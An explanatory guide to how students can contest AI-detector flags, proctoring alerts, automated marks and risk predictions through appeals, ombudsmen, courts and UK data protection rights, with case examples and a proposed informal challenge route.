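# How students can challenge decisions made or influenced by AI in education

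## What students challenge and the routes they already have

Schools and universities use software to check essays for AI-generated text, monitor online exams, mark written answers and predict which students will do well or drop out. An algorithmic outcome is a flag, score, mark, prediction or decision about a student that such software produced or materially influenced. Students who dispute one mostly have to use their institution's general procedures for disputes about marks, misconduct or poor service. Which procedure they can use depends on what the software produced and what a person then did with it.

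The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student complaints ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, handled a case that passed through several of these procedures. According to a summary in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series, a higher education provider alleged that large sections of an essay by a student with autism were AI-generated, and it had a report on the essay from AI-detection software. The student denied using AI and sent in details of their planning, preparation and notes, but said they could not attend a disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel considered the written evidence, compared the essay with the student's other work and decided that the student had committed academic misconduct. The student got a zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass.

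The student appealed, pointing out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay of theirs and that they had been found not to have used AI that time. The provider rejected the appeal, and the student went to the OIA, which upheld the complaint. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay itself as well as the software report. But it found that the panel had not properly considered the planning evidence, had relied on some material that the student never saw, and had not given sufficient reasons. The provider reconsidered the case and decided that there had been no misconduct.

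The software in this story produced a flag, an alert that something may need examination. The panel made a finding, an authorised person's or panel's decision that a student did or did not break the rules. Only a finding should affect a student's record, but an investigation can affect it earlier. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University whose transcript carried the words "results withheld" while the university investigated an AI allegation. It took six months to clear her. She is convinced that the incomplete transcript contributed to her missing out on a graduate job, though nobody outside can check that.

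A penalty on one assignment can have wider consequences. The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* describes a student at the University of North Georgia who got a zero on one flagged paper. The zero lowered her grade average, and she lost a scholarship as a result.

### Four kinds of algorithmic outcome

Turnitin tells instructors in *Using the AI Writing Report* that its AI-writing detector needs at least 300 words of continuous prose and does not work reliably on poetry, code, bullet points or annotated bibliographies. The detector reports the percentage of qualifying prose it classes as likely AI-generated and highlights the passages. Between 1% and 19%, it shows an asterisk instead of a number because Turnitin's own tests found more false positives (human writing wrongly flagged as AI) at low percentages. The instructor has to interpret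 the report, and Turnitin advises against using it as the sole basis for action against a student. Students see the report only if the instructor makes it available.

An AI-detection score is a detector's estimate concerning AI-generated text in a submission, but what the percentage measures may differ between companies. Michigan Public (2025) carried a story about Ailsa Ostovitz, a high-school student in Maryland whose teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. A similar figure from Turnitin would instead be the estimated share of the text that was AI-generated. A teacher has to know which estimate a product makes before asking how accurate it is. In a Center for Democracy and Technology poll cited by The Independent, 43% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they used detectors in 2024/25.

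Respondus Monitor, an exam-monitoring system, records students through a webcam during online tests and combines the video with information about the student's device, network connection and actions in the exam. It flags events such as "Missing from Frame" or an attempt to switch applications, and uses them to assign a review priority of low, medium or high. The instructor can watch the recording at each flagged moment. Respondus tells instructors that "flags aren't cheating", and many flagged events appear innocent, such as a dropped internet connection or repeated warnings about bad lighting. The instructor also chooses how strict the system is, which changes both the flags and the priority, so identical behaviour could look worse in one course than in another.

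Texas uses automated marking on a large scale in STAAR, its state school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), developers train a scoring engine on answers marked by people, and the engine then gives every English-language written answer its first score. At least a quarter of the answers also go to human scorers, including those where the engine reports low confidence, often because they sit on the border between two scores, and those with unusual features such as very few words or unfamiliar vocabulary. The engine's score is final unless a person also scores the answer, in which case the person's score counts. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that computers score roughly three-quarters of the answers.

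The remaining kind is scores and predictions that help staff choose whom to admit or support. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, uses an AI model as one of two readers of applicants' short essays, and Fortune (2025) reported that the system was running that autumn. Both readers score on a 12-point scale. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points, and admissions staff make the final decision.

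Systems that predict which students need support use school records instead of essays. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes a model that uses attendance, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and the number of times a student changed school in the past year. It applies logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, to produce a dropout risk between 0 and 1. A student with a risk above 0.15 counts as "at risk", and one at 0.35 or higher as "extremely at risk". School officials then decide what to do, such as providing small-group help or a mentor.

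A threshold of 0.15 is low because, by the model's estimate, a student just above it has about an 85% chance of not dropping out. Clausen and colleagues also cite a review in which roughly a fifth to a third of the students whom such systems had identified as at risk graduated without any intervention. An unneeded offer of mentoring does less harm than an unfounded cheating allegation, and the worse mistake may be failing to identify a student who then gets no help.

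Contesting a prediction is also a different exercise from contesting a flag. Wisconsin used to give schools a score from 0 to 100 for each student's likelihood of graduating on time. A score of 60, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explained, meant that 60% of earlier students with very similar data had done so. A student could show that the attendance figure was wrong. They could hardly show that the 60 was wrong, since it described other people. (The department withdrew the scores in October 2023 and said it was evaluating the system's future.)

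### How much the software decides

Software makes the decision if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes, as the Texas engine's does for every answer that no person scores. Software recommends if its output feeds into a decision that a person makes, as at Virginia Tech. Software starts an inquiry if it only points a person towards something to examine. Turnitin and Respondus give their flags this role, and Wisconsin called its scores "a starting point for inquiry".

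Virginia Tech says its model "does not make decisions". That is true of admission itself, but the model does determine whether a second person reads an essay. Two people used to read every essay, and now a second person reads one only when the model's score and the first reader's differ by more than two points.

A detector result that is meant to be a starting point can also become the decision in practice. Ostovitz's teacher lowered her grade after the detector result without answering her objection. At Australian Catholic University, the facts are in dispute. Bergin reported that emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One paramedic student, with 84% of an essay highlighted, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor,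 said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, and that about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed after investigation. Her claim of immediate dismissal is hard to reconcile with the accounts of students who told the ABC that they had waited months to hear they had done nothing wrong. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

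A student would benefit from finding out whether a person examined anything besides the score, but cannot learn this from a product manual.

### Routes inside the institution

Talking to the teacher is the quickest route and can settle the matter in an afternoon, but it depends entirely on the teacher. Ostovitz wrote to her teacher through the school's online platform, said she had not used AI and asked for a check with a different detector. Michigan Public reported that the teacher never replied.

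Requesting a re-mark means asking somebody to score the work again or to check how the marker arrived at the score. Students at the University of Melbourne can ask their subject coordinator for a review, but the university's *Academic decisions* page warns that simply disagreeing with a mark is not a valid ground for complaint, whereas an error in how staff conducted or assessed the task is. This is because marking involves academic judgement, an expert opinion on academic matters such as the quality of work, and appeal bodies and ombudsmen generally will not replace that judgement with their own. In Texas, a parent who has concerns about a computer's score can ask for a person to rescore the work. The request has to go through the school district, and there is a fee unless the score changes.

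In a misconduct hearing, unlike the other routes, the institution brings the case and the student responds. Most findings in disputes over AI-writing flags are made there. The burden of proof is on the provider, according to the OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct. The usual standard is the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. A panel may have evidence besides a detection score. In another case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series, Turnitin had indicated a high proportion of AI-generated text in a postgraduate essay, and the essay cited sources that did not exist. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The provider gave the false references significant weight, upheld the allegation and failed the student on the module.

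Complaints and appeals are easy to confuse, and universities do not always keep them separate. An older edition of the *Quality Code*, a British reference document for higher education, defined a complaint as a specific concern about the provision of a course or a related academic service. One MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic and that a detection tool had found part of the feedback to be AI-generated. The provider replied that staff had used a set template and no AI, and the OIA found the complaint Not Justified.

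A formal academic appeal is the procedure in an institution's regulations for reviewing a completed decision, usually about a student's marks, progress or award, on limited grounds. Typical grounds in the OIA's *What is an academic appeal?* are a procedural irregularity, bias or a reasonable perception of bias, and personal circumstances that the student had good reason not to disclose earlier. They do not include the claim that a score was wrong, although a student can sometimes recast that claim as a complaint about procedure.

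Universities use different names for the routes students can take to challenge a decision. Washington State University lists separate requests to appeal an academic-integrity decision, challenge an enrolment hold, remove a board member and delay a sanction. Applicants to Melbourne who think the university overlooked their information must ask for a selection review before they can appeal, and the review does not reassess academic merit where the original decision was correct. At the University of Houston-Downtown, a senior accused of submitting AI-generated journal entries had to take his "appeal" first to the professor who had accused him. The professor and then the department chair turned him down. A committee of four deans then ruled for him because of concerns about the reliability and consistency of the evidence, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being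 accused of handing in assignments*. It is unclear from that account whether the professor had used a detector.

### Ombudsmen and courts

An ombudsman is an independent body that examines how an institution treated a student. It often sends a case back to the institution instead of deciding it. In the two misconduct cases above, the OIA did not rule on whether either student had used AI. It recommended that one provider reconsider the case. It pointed out that the other had not explained why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive, and invited that provider to offer a settlement. The provider offered to look at the case again, and the student accepted.

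The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI, even though it understands that AI-related misconduct cases are rising within institutions. It suggests that students who avoid a heavy penalty may be less likely to complain, so its published cases probably involve heavier penalties than most.

Australia created a similar body in 2025. The National Student Ombudsman's *NSO Annual Report 2024-25* records 1,470 complaints between 1 February and 30 June of that year, about all subjects, not only AI. The third most common category was misconduct and unmet academic requirements. The Australian Department of Education notes that the service is free to students.

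Going to court is the last resort and usually the most expensive route, but it can work. The law firm Steptoe describes *Newby v. Adelphi University*, in which an undergraduate successfully sued his university after it accused him of using generative AI on an essay that his professor had checked with Turnitin.

### The challenge route

A student who believes the software got it wrong has no obvious route on this list. The teacher may not answer, the misconduct hearing may never take place, and a formal academic appeal requires grounds. A challenge route would fill this gap by giving students an accessible way to have a person re-examine an algorithmic outcome without first meeting the grounds for an appeal. Partial examples exist, but the challenge route is a proposal rather than an established standard, and few institutions use the name.

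The Texas rescore is one of the closer matches to the definition. The family needs no procedural ground, and a person scores the answer again. But the fee and the district's control over requests make it less accessible than the definition requires, and it covers only marks. Melbourne's review by a subject coordinator is closer to the student and involves no panel, but the university's warning about merely disagreeing with a mark may put off someone whose only argument is that the mark is wrong.

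## How a challenge differs from a formal academic appeal

A student needs no particular grounds to challenge a decision, and an AI detector's mistake is a strong reason to do so, but it may not count as grounds for a formal academic appeal.

### How an appeal works

An appeal starts from a completed decision. Students at the University of Gloucestershire cannot appeal against provisional marks, and they can appeal only once against a decision of a board of examiners, the committee that confirms results. In Australia, Adelaide University's *Reviews and appeals* lists the decisions students can appeal, including misconduct outcomes, final grades and refusals to re-mark work. The list does not include flags or risk scores, so a student could complain about a flag but could not appeal until somebody had acted on it.

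A formal appeal must fit a permitted ground. At the University of Cambridge, the Office of Student Conduct, Complaints and Appeals (OSCCA) handles requests to review exam results. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* lists four grounds: a procedural irregularity that affected the result, actual or perceived bias, teaching lost to events such as strikes, and, for some degrees, serious illness that the examiners did not know about. Adelaide University accepts appeals based on previously unavailable evidence that would have made a material difference, a failure to follow university policy, or a disproportionate penalty. In the United States, Cornerstone University's *Academic Appeal Policy* allows appeals for procedural error, demonstrable bias, relevant information that was not reasonably available at the time, and a sanction out of proportion to the conduct. None of the three universities lists a wrong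 decision as a ground in itself.

Adelaide and Cornerstone use the same grounds of appeal for marks and misconduct findings. The OIA's *Good Practice Framework* recommends a separate route for misconduct appeals, to avoid confusion with appeals about marks.

Deadlines are short. Adelaide students usually have 10 working days to request a review of a final grade and 20 working days for most other decisions. For some decisions, students must go through this review before they can appeal. Cornerstone allows 30 calendar days for a written appeal.

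Staff first check whether an appeal is on time and based on a permitted ground, and many appeals go no further. Cambridge received 122 requests for exam reviews in 2024-25, investigated 55 and upheld 17, or about one in seven of all requests. The university's Office of Student Conduct, Complaints and Appeals says a large proportion of requests question academic judgement, which the procedure does not cover.

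An appeal that passes this check may not reach a hearing. According to the OIA's *Good Practice Framework*, the investigation can consist of collecting existing documents, such as marking and moderation records. At Adelaide, an appeals assessor can negotiate an outcome, decide that the appeal has no grounds or refer it to the Student Appeals Committee. The student can attend the committee's meeting with a support person. At Cornerstone, a dean decides an appeal against a grade that a faculty member gave, and the dean's decision is final.

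In England and Wales, a student who loses can normally ask for a further review inside the institution. The reviewer considers whether staff followed the procedure and reached a reasonable outcome, usually without reopening the issues. If the review also fails, the provider sends a Completion of Procedures Letter, and the student has 12 months from its date to complain to the OIA. (The OIA (2026) opened a consultation in May on changes to its scheme, including the time limit.) The OIA's *COP Letter Guidance Note* (2019) says providers should issue the letter even if they believe the dispute is about academic judgement and therefore outside the OIA's remit, because the OIA decides what it can consider.

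Australian students can complain to the National Student Ombudsman about an appeal procedure or about a decision that their provider has not clearly explained. The ombudsman's *Complaints* page says the ombudsman can recommend that a provider change or reconsider a decision. The University of Sydney's *External review* page says the ombudsman cannot make the new decision itself.

### The academic judgement rule

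The Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The OIA's *Guidance on the Rules* defines this as a judgement for which the opinion of an academic expert is essential. Marks and degree classifications normally qualify. Many other decisions academics make do not qualify, including decisions about the facts, how to handle the evidence and whether a procedure was fair.

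English courts also avoid ruling on academic judgement. In *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*, Mr Justice Males (2013) reviewed earlier cases in which judges had reasoned that courts are badly placed to assess academic merit. In one, a judge accepted that a mark might have been harsh but held that a student could not challenge it in court if the examiner had given it in good faith. Australia's National Student Ombudsman also excludes grades. However, in *Introduction to the National Student Ombudsman*, a podcast from the Australian disability-education organisation ADCET, a member of the ombudsman's staff said it might consider the policy or process behind a grade.

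The rule makes sense because a judge would probably re-mark a chemistry exam worse than a chemist would. But this reasoning depends on a chemist having marked the exam in the first place.

Suppose software gives an essay 52 and the student thinks it deserves 65. The OIA's *Good Practice Framework* has a similar example, in which a student appeals because an exam mark does not reflect their hard work. The provider rejects the appeal because the student disputes the marker's academic judgement and does not allege a procedural error. The student with the automated mark could argue that no academic judged the essay. Males wrote that the exclusion requires "an exercise of judgment", which supports this argument, though his case did not concern automated marking. A university could answer that the mark became the examiners' own judgement when they confirmed it.

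According to the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* page, students may also make representations about an exam if they have substantive evidence that irregularity, bias or "inadequate assessment" made the judgement unreliable. A student whose answer no person had read could try to argue that this was inadequate assessment. However, OSCCA's current list does not include inadequate assessment as a separate ground, so the student would probably have to present it as a procedural irregularity.

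A student may have no ground to appeal a misconduct finding even when it is false. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags a student's essay, staff disclose the report, hear the student and follow every step of the procedure, and the panel accepts the detector's result. There was no procedural irregularity or bias against the student, and the student's drafts are not new evidence because the student had them all along.

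A student's best chance is to challenge how people relied on the software, rather than the software itself. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student whose work Turnitin had flagged, and who said they had only used Google to find synonyms. The student could not get a ruling that Turnitin was wrong, but the OIA criticised the university for not considering whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers. It found the complaint only partly justified, because the university had reasonably concluded that the student had also colluded with somebody else.

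Doyle Clayton, a law firm that represents students, also advises that a successful appeal usually depends on showing a failure in the process. This gives an advantage to students who can find someone to help them argue that the process was flawed, not just that they wrote the work themselves.

### Who wrote it and how good it is

Whether a student wrote an essay is a question of fact, like whether they took notes into an exam, while whether it deserves a first-class mark is a matter of academic judgement. Under the OIA's guidance, deciding questions of fact does not involve academic judgement, so an appeal body or ombudsman ought to be able to review a dispute about authorship easily.

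Questions of fact and academic judgement are not always easy to separate, because staff often use academic opinions to establish the facts. The OIA's *Disciplinary procedures* sorts typical questions into these two groups. Whether the student bought an essay online and whether they intended to cheat are questions of fact. But the OIA treats two questions that often arise in AI cases as matters of academic judgement: whether the standard of the work is suspiciously out of line with the student's other work, and whether the student's notes support their claim to have written it. It also says that interpreting detection software will involve academic judgement.

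That last position makes most sense for text-matching software, which finds passages that also appear elsewhere. A lecturer can open the source and see whether the student cited it properly. An AI-detection score gives the lecturer no source to check. Deciding how much a score of 84% proves requires statistics, which most lecturers who receive such scores don't teach. The OIA treats the question of whether an academic has given an opinion outside their area of competence as open to review. A student could therefore accept that a historian's view of an essay's argument is an academic judgement, but argue that the historian's reading of a Turnitin AI-detection score is not.

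In *Mustafa*, a plagiarism case that predates AI detectors, the court distinguished findings that rest on academic judgement from those that don't. Hazim Mustafa, a master's student at Queen Mary University of London, got no marks for an essay on the Dubai Metro. The university told him that 32% of it matched a website on railway technology. He had copied passages word for word without quotation marks, but he argued that the source numbers he had put in square brackets after many of the paragraphs were enough acknowledgement. The OIA refused to review the finding, saying it was a matter of academic judgement.

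Males held that plagiarism findings often, but not always, involve academic judgement. If a student handed in an entire internet article as their own work, software would show 100% copying and nobody would need an expert to interpret it. Mustafa still lost, because deciding whether his bracketed numbers were a proper acknowledgement meant applying academic conventions, which was an academic judgement. Males added that the exclusion would not necessarily cover a complaint that the university had reached its finding unfairly.

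The OIA says that penalties do not normally involve academic judgement, and it had reviewed the penalty in *Mustafa* on that basis. Males declined to endorse this view and left the question open, because choosing a penalty to protect the integrity of a degree could be academic in some sense.

A university cannot prevent review of a decision just by calling it academic. *Gopikrishna v Office of Independent Adjudicator Higher Education*, a case report in the law magazine *Counsel*, describes a student who won in court after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) upheld her university's decision to end her medical studies. The court held that the OIA could have looked critically at the claim of academic judgement and considered whether the university had ignored relevant matters.

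In OIA case CS072506, an MBA student complained that AI had written part of their dissertation feedback. In such disputes, it is usually the provider that accuses the student of using AI. The student wanted more detailed feedback and asked the provider to reconsider the dissertation. The provider denied using AI. It said that detection tools were not conclusive and that the flagged passages did not differ noticeably in tone or style from the rest of the feedback.

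The OIA did not uphold the complaint, but it treated the two parts differently. It examined how the provider had weighed the evidence about who wrote the feedback, and decided that it was reasonable to trust the marker's account of the marking more than the detector. It said it could not consider whether the feedback was any good, because the student was challenging the marker's academic judgement. It also concluded that the provider had followed its marking and moderation procedures. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

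Students accused of using AI can take some comfort from this case. A university argued that an AI detector was unreliable, and the ombudsman (the OIA) agreed that the university could prefer a person's account of their own work. But the OIA decided only that the university's choice was reasonable. It did not say that a panel has to believe a student who denies using AI, and a panel might fairly want drafts or notes as well.

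### The two routes side by side

The left-hand column of the table describes the proposed challenge route. The right-hand column describes common practice in appeals, which varies between institutions.

| | Challenge route | Formal academic appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An algorithmic outcome, such as a flag or an automated mark | A completed decision, such as a confirmed mark or a misconduct finding |
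| Timing | As soon as the student learns of the outcome, preferably before it affects a mark or record | After the decision and within a fixed period, such as 30 calendar days at Cornerstone University |
| Grounds | None; the student explains what seems wrong | A short list, usually including procedural error and often bias, new evidence or a disproportionate penalty |
| Decision-maker | A person who can examine the work and change the outcome | A senior member of staff, assessor or panel, normally with no earlier involvement |
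| Evidence | A brief explanation and any notes or drafts the student has | A written case with documents; late evidence may need a good excuse |
| Remedy | Correct or withdraw the outcome, or confirm it with reasons | Reverse the decision, change the penalty or send the case back |
| Effect on later rights | Should leave the right to appeal intact | Completes the internal process; in England and Wales, the final letter opens the way to the OIA |

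### The case for a separate route

The most obvious advantage of an informal challenge is speed. A Cambridge student asked for a formal exam review because they seemed to have received no mark for a question they had answered. A case handler sent them to their department's informal mark check, which found a transcription error. The university corrected the mark, and the student withdrew the formal request. The exam reviews that Cambridge investigated took 50 days on average, and only 16% met the target of 38 days. A missing mark is much easier to check than the authorship of an essay, so this comparison overstates the advantage of the informal route. But some software errors are just as easy to check, such as an attendance figure that belongs to another student.

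The OIA considers it good practice to complete a formal appeal and any review of it within 90 calendar days, which is most of a term. AI cases may be making waits longer. The Eyeopener (2026), Toronto Metropolitan University's student newspaper, reported that academic misconduct accounted for 120 of one office's roughly 400 student consultations between May and December 2025, and that misconduct cases were taking longer to process. The ombudsperson at Canada's University of Victoria saw a 23% rise in students with academic-integrity cases between 2023 and 2024. The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases* says that many or most of these cases involved AI, and that decision-makers were struggling to keep up. Quick re-examinations could shorten such queues by removing obvious mistakes, but could lengthen them if every student whose work was flagged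 asked for one.

A challenge would also take less effort, which matters to a student who is in the middle of exams and has never read the regulations. Cornerstone expects a form and all the supporting evidence with an appeal, but the OIA says students raising informal concerns should not normally need to fill in a form or provide significant evidence.

The best argument for a route separate from appeals is that it can correct a mistake before it does any damage. Until an exam board confirms the marks, a lecturer who finds that an automated mark is wrong can often just fix it. Appeals generally begin after confirmation, when an individual member of staff can rarely change a mark without going back to the board.

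Misconduct procedures already include a step similar to a challenge. The OIA recommends giving students an initial chance to respond to an allegation, so that a member of staff can drop it if it was a mistake. Under the University of Oxford's *Academic Disciplinary Procedure* (2026), in force since September, the chair of examiners or the department normally considers a matter before anyone reports it to the Proctors, the officers who handle student discipline. An examination board can deal with poor academic practice without reporting it. But the institution decides whether and when to start these procedures. A challenge route would let the student start the process, including when software has affected a mark or prediction and nobody has alleged misconduct.

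### The case against

Universities already have many procedures. At Adelaide, for example, some students must request a decision review before they can appeal, so a challenge could become a third stage. A sceptic might also argue that a challenge is just a new name for informal resolution, which already exists.

A challenge route has to guarantee a re-examination of the outcome, whereas an ordinary informal meeting may offer only an explanation. In an example from the OIA's *Good Practice Framework*, a student worried about a result meets the head of department, who explains how staff marked and moderated the work and checks that the database shows the right mark. The student goes away reassured, but nobody reads the work again. That might be fine when two lecturers have marked it, but it would not help a student whose essay only software had marked. A university that added guaranteed re-examination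 to its existing procedures would meet most of the proposal, whatever it called the process.

An extra step can also use up the time for an appeal. Cornerstone students must first try to resolve the matter with the faculty member. They have 10 business days to make contact, and the faculty member has another 10 to respond and meet them. Those 20 business days take up 28 calendar days. The 30-day limit for a written appeal runs from the original notification, so a student who uses all the time allowed for the informal step has two days left to write the appeal. A student who does not notice that both periods start on the same day could lose the right to appeal while following the instructions. Adelaide University avoids this problem by giving students 20 working days from the date of the review outcome to appeal. Any institution that adds a challenge route should do the same, or pause the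 appeal deadline until the challenge is over.

Informal pressure to settle is harder to prevent. An innocent student may accept a small penalty today because the alternative is a hearing in two months, just before graduation. That penalty can count against them later. In one OIA example, a tutor treats an unmarked quotation as poor academic practice and takes no further action, but records the discussion so that staff can consider it if they suspect the student again. In another, a provider decides that a small amount of copying is plagiarism because the student already has a penalty for similar poor practice. A student who accepted a warning over a false AI flag could look like a repeat offender if the detector wrongly flagged their work again.

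The OIA therefore advises providers to tell students, before they agree to a penalty, whether it will go on their record and count in future proceedings. It also advises letting students appeal against a decision or penalty at this early stage. In Oxford's formal stage, a Proctor can decide a case alone only if the student consents; otherwise it goes to a panel. The simplest protection in a challenge route would be to exclude penalties from it. The reviewer could withdraw a flag, correct a mark or leave the matter unchanged, and anyone who wanted to punish the student would have to use the misconduct procedure.

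These objections are mostly about bad design, and Adelaide's deadline rule shows that at least one of them has a simple solution. The risk of overload is more serious. If reviewers had five minutes for each challenge, students would wait a week for someone to approve the software's answer without properly checking it.

### Why students still need appeals

A challenge cannot replace an appeal, because a decision can be unfair even when the software's output is correct. A student who did use AI may still have received a disproportionate penalty or faced a panel that withheld evidence. All 17 of the exam reviews that OSCCA upheld involved procedural irregularities, and four also involved bias. Re-examining the students' answers would not necessarily have uncovered either problem.

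The person who handles a challenge can make mistakes too, and may work in the same department as the lecturer who trusted the software. An appeal gives the student somebody with no earlier involvement, a written decision and, at many institutions, access to a body that can overturn a confirmed result. In England and Wales it also leads to the OIA, which normally reviews a complaint once the provider's internal processes are complete. If universities replaced appeals with informal challenges, students could find themselves with nothing to take to the ombudsman. (Any statutory right to contest an automated decision would be separate.)

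Students should not have to choose between the two routes, and losing a challenge should not weaken a later appeal. Adelaide accepts new evidence in an appeal only if it was not previously available, and the OIA says providers may apply a similar limit when they review a formal decision. If a student showed their drafts to a lecturer during an informal challenge and the lecturer kept no record, the appeal assessor could reject the drafts as late. The reviewer should therefore record what the student submitted and the reviewer's decision about it, and put that record in the file for any later hearing or appeal.

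## When the law requires human review

British and European data protection law can entitle a student to have a person review an automated decision, even if the student has no grounds for an appeal. The United States has no general equivalent, so students there depend on constitutional due process at public institutions and on the institution's own rules at private ones.

The data protection right applies only if there is a decision about the student, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no person played a meaningful part in making it. Disputes over AI detectors will often depend on the last condition, because a lecturer or panel usually signs off the result.

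Students' written work falls under these laws because it is personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data.

### The three tests in UK law

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* states that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Article 22 mostly prohibited significant decisions made without human involvement, but the new articles allow most of them if the organisation offers safeguards.

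Article 22A contains the definitions, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. To make such a decision, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. This restriction could affect exam-monitoring software that identifies students by their faces, because biometric data used for identification counts as sensitive. Article 22D lets a minister define meaningful human involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

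The UK regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO (2026) announced that it would become the Information Commission on 30 September. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, and its *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report published on 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. For now, the draft is good evidence of how the regulator interprets the law, but a court could interpret the law differently.

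**Is there a decision?** The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) interprets "decision" broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. A detector's flag could qualify. But a system does not make a decision if it only applies a rule a person has already set. The ICO's example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others. Software that marks a multiple-choice test against a lecturer's answer key probably doesn't make a decision either. Software that scores an essay is different, because nobody set out in advance what mark that essay should get.

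**Is the decision's effect significant?** The ICO includes access to education among the things a significant decision may affect, and gives awarding grades as an example. A zero on a final essay, with any reassessment capped at a pass, would probably be significant, whereas a low score on a practice quiz probably has no lasting effect. A flag sent to a lecturer may have no significant effect at first, but it could have one if the university withholds the student's results because of it. The same outcome can also affect students differently. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently separate the people who will suffer significant effects from those who won't.

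**Was a person meaningfully involved?** Under Article 22A, a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, even if a person formally issued it. The ICO expects the person to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, consider the relevant data and understand the system's limitations and risks. Universities may struggle with the last requirement, because a lecturer who does not know whether a score of 84% means a probability or a share of the text can hardly understand the score's limitations.

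The person must do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, nor is it enough that people designed the system. If a British exam board copied the Texas arrangement, in which people score at least a quarter of written answers, the marks on answers no person saw would still be solely automated.

In one ICO example, a manager reviews records from an automatic clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, which counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, describes software that rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager who has been trained to review all the scores only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager could have read the candidates' answers and had the power to overrule the software.

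The ICO found that most of the employers it dealt with thought their software only supported decisions, while the evidence suggested that in practice the software often made them. The ICO did not study universities, but a lecturer with 120 essays to mark has much the same reason as a busy hiring manager to accept the software's score without checking it.

### What the university must then do

If a decision meets all three tests, Article 22C requires the university to tell the student about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

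The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says organisations must explain the particular decision, including how they reached it and which factors contributed to it. A general privacy notice does not satisfy this duty to inform. Organisations must also understand the factors well enough to explain them, which would be difficult for a university that has bought a detector and knows only that it highlighted four paragraphs.

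Representations are the student's side of the story, including information the university missed, such as drafts or notes. Human intervention means a person then reviews the decision and can change it. The ICO says the reviewer should have the authority and training to do this, see all the data the system used and consider the student's evidence. The university must act on the request within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

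The ICO distinguishes human intervention, which comes after an automated decision, from human involvement, which comes before it. As a result, a student has fewer statutory rights when a lecturer reviews the work properly before deciding. Article 22C probably applies if the lecturer never opens the essay, but it does not apply if the lecturer reads the essay carefully and wrongly concludes that AI wrote it, because that decision is not solely automated.

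Article 22C is the closest British law comes to a challenge route. A student does not have to show procedural error or bias, and the article has no exception for academic judgement, which defeats most appeals against marks. It entitles the student to a real review but not to a particular result, so the reviewer can read an essay and confirm a mark of zero. Unlike a full challenge route, it does not cover flags with no significant effect or any decision in which a person was properly involved.

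### Exam data

A university might cite the exam exemption in British data protection law when a student asks about an automated mark. Under Schedule 2 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, people have no right of access to the information they recorded during an exam. "Exam" here means any examination used to determine someone's knowledge or ability, and can include an assessment of their work. The ICO's *Guidance for teachers and schools on students' access to information* applies this definition to students' own written work and assessments as well as mock exams.

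The exam exemption does not remove the right to contest a decision. Better Regulation's *UK GDPR provisions to be restricted*, a 2024 copy of the schedule, lists the provisions that the exemption disapplies. They are the rights to information and access in Articles 13 to 15 and the general principles that correspond to them. Article 22 is not on the list. The ICO's *A guide to the data protection exemptions* describes the exemption in the same way, although the ICO is reviewing that page because of the 2025 Act.

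The exemption also doesn't let a university withhold its own records. Students can request their marks, examiners' comments and the minutes of appeal panels, according to the ICO's *Exam results*. A detector's report on an essay is the university's information, not the student's writing, so the student should be able to request it too.

However, the university may be able to delay its answer. If a student asks for the information used to determine their results before the results are out, the university has until five months after the request or 40 days after the results, whichever comes first, to provide it. A student under investigation could have had the hearing by then. The delay applies to requests under Article 15, the general right of access, but, as the schedule is worded, not to the explanation that Article 22C requires, so a student with an automated mark should ask for both.

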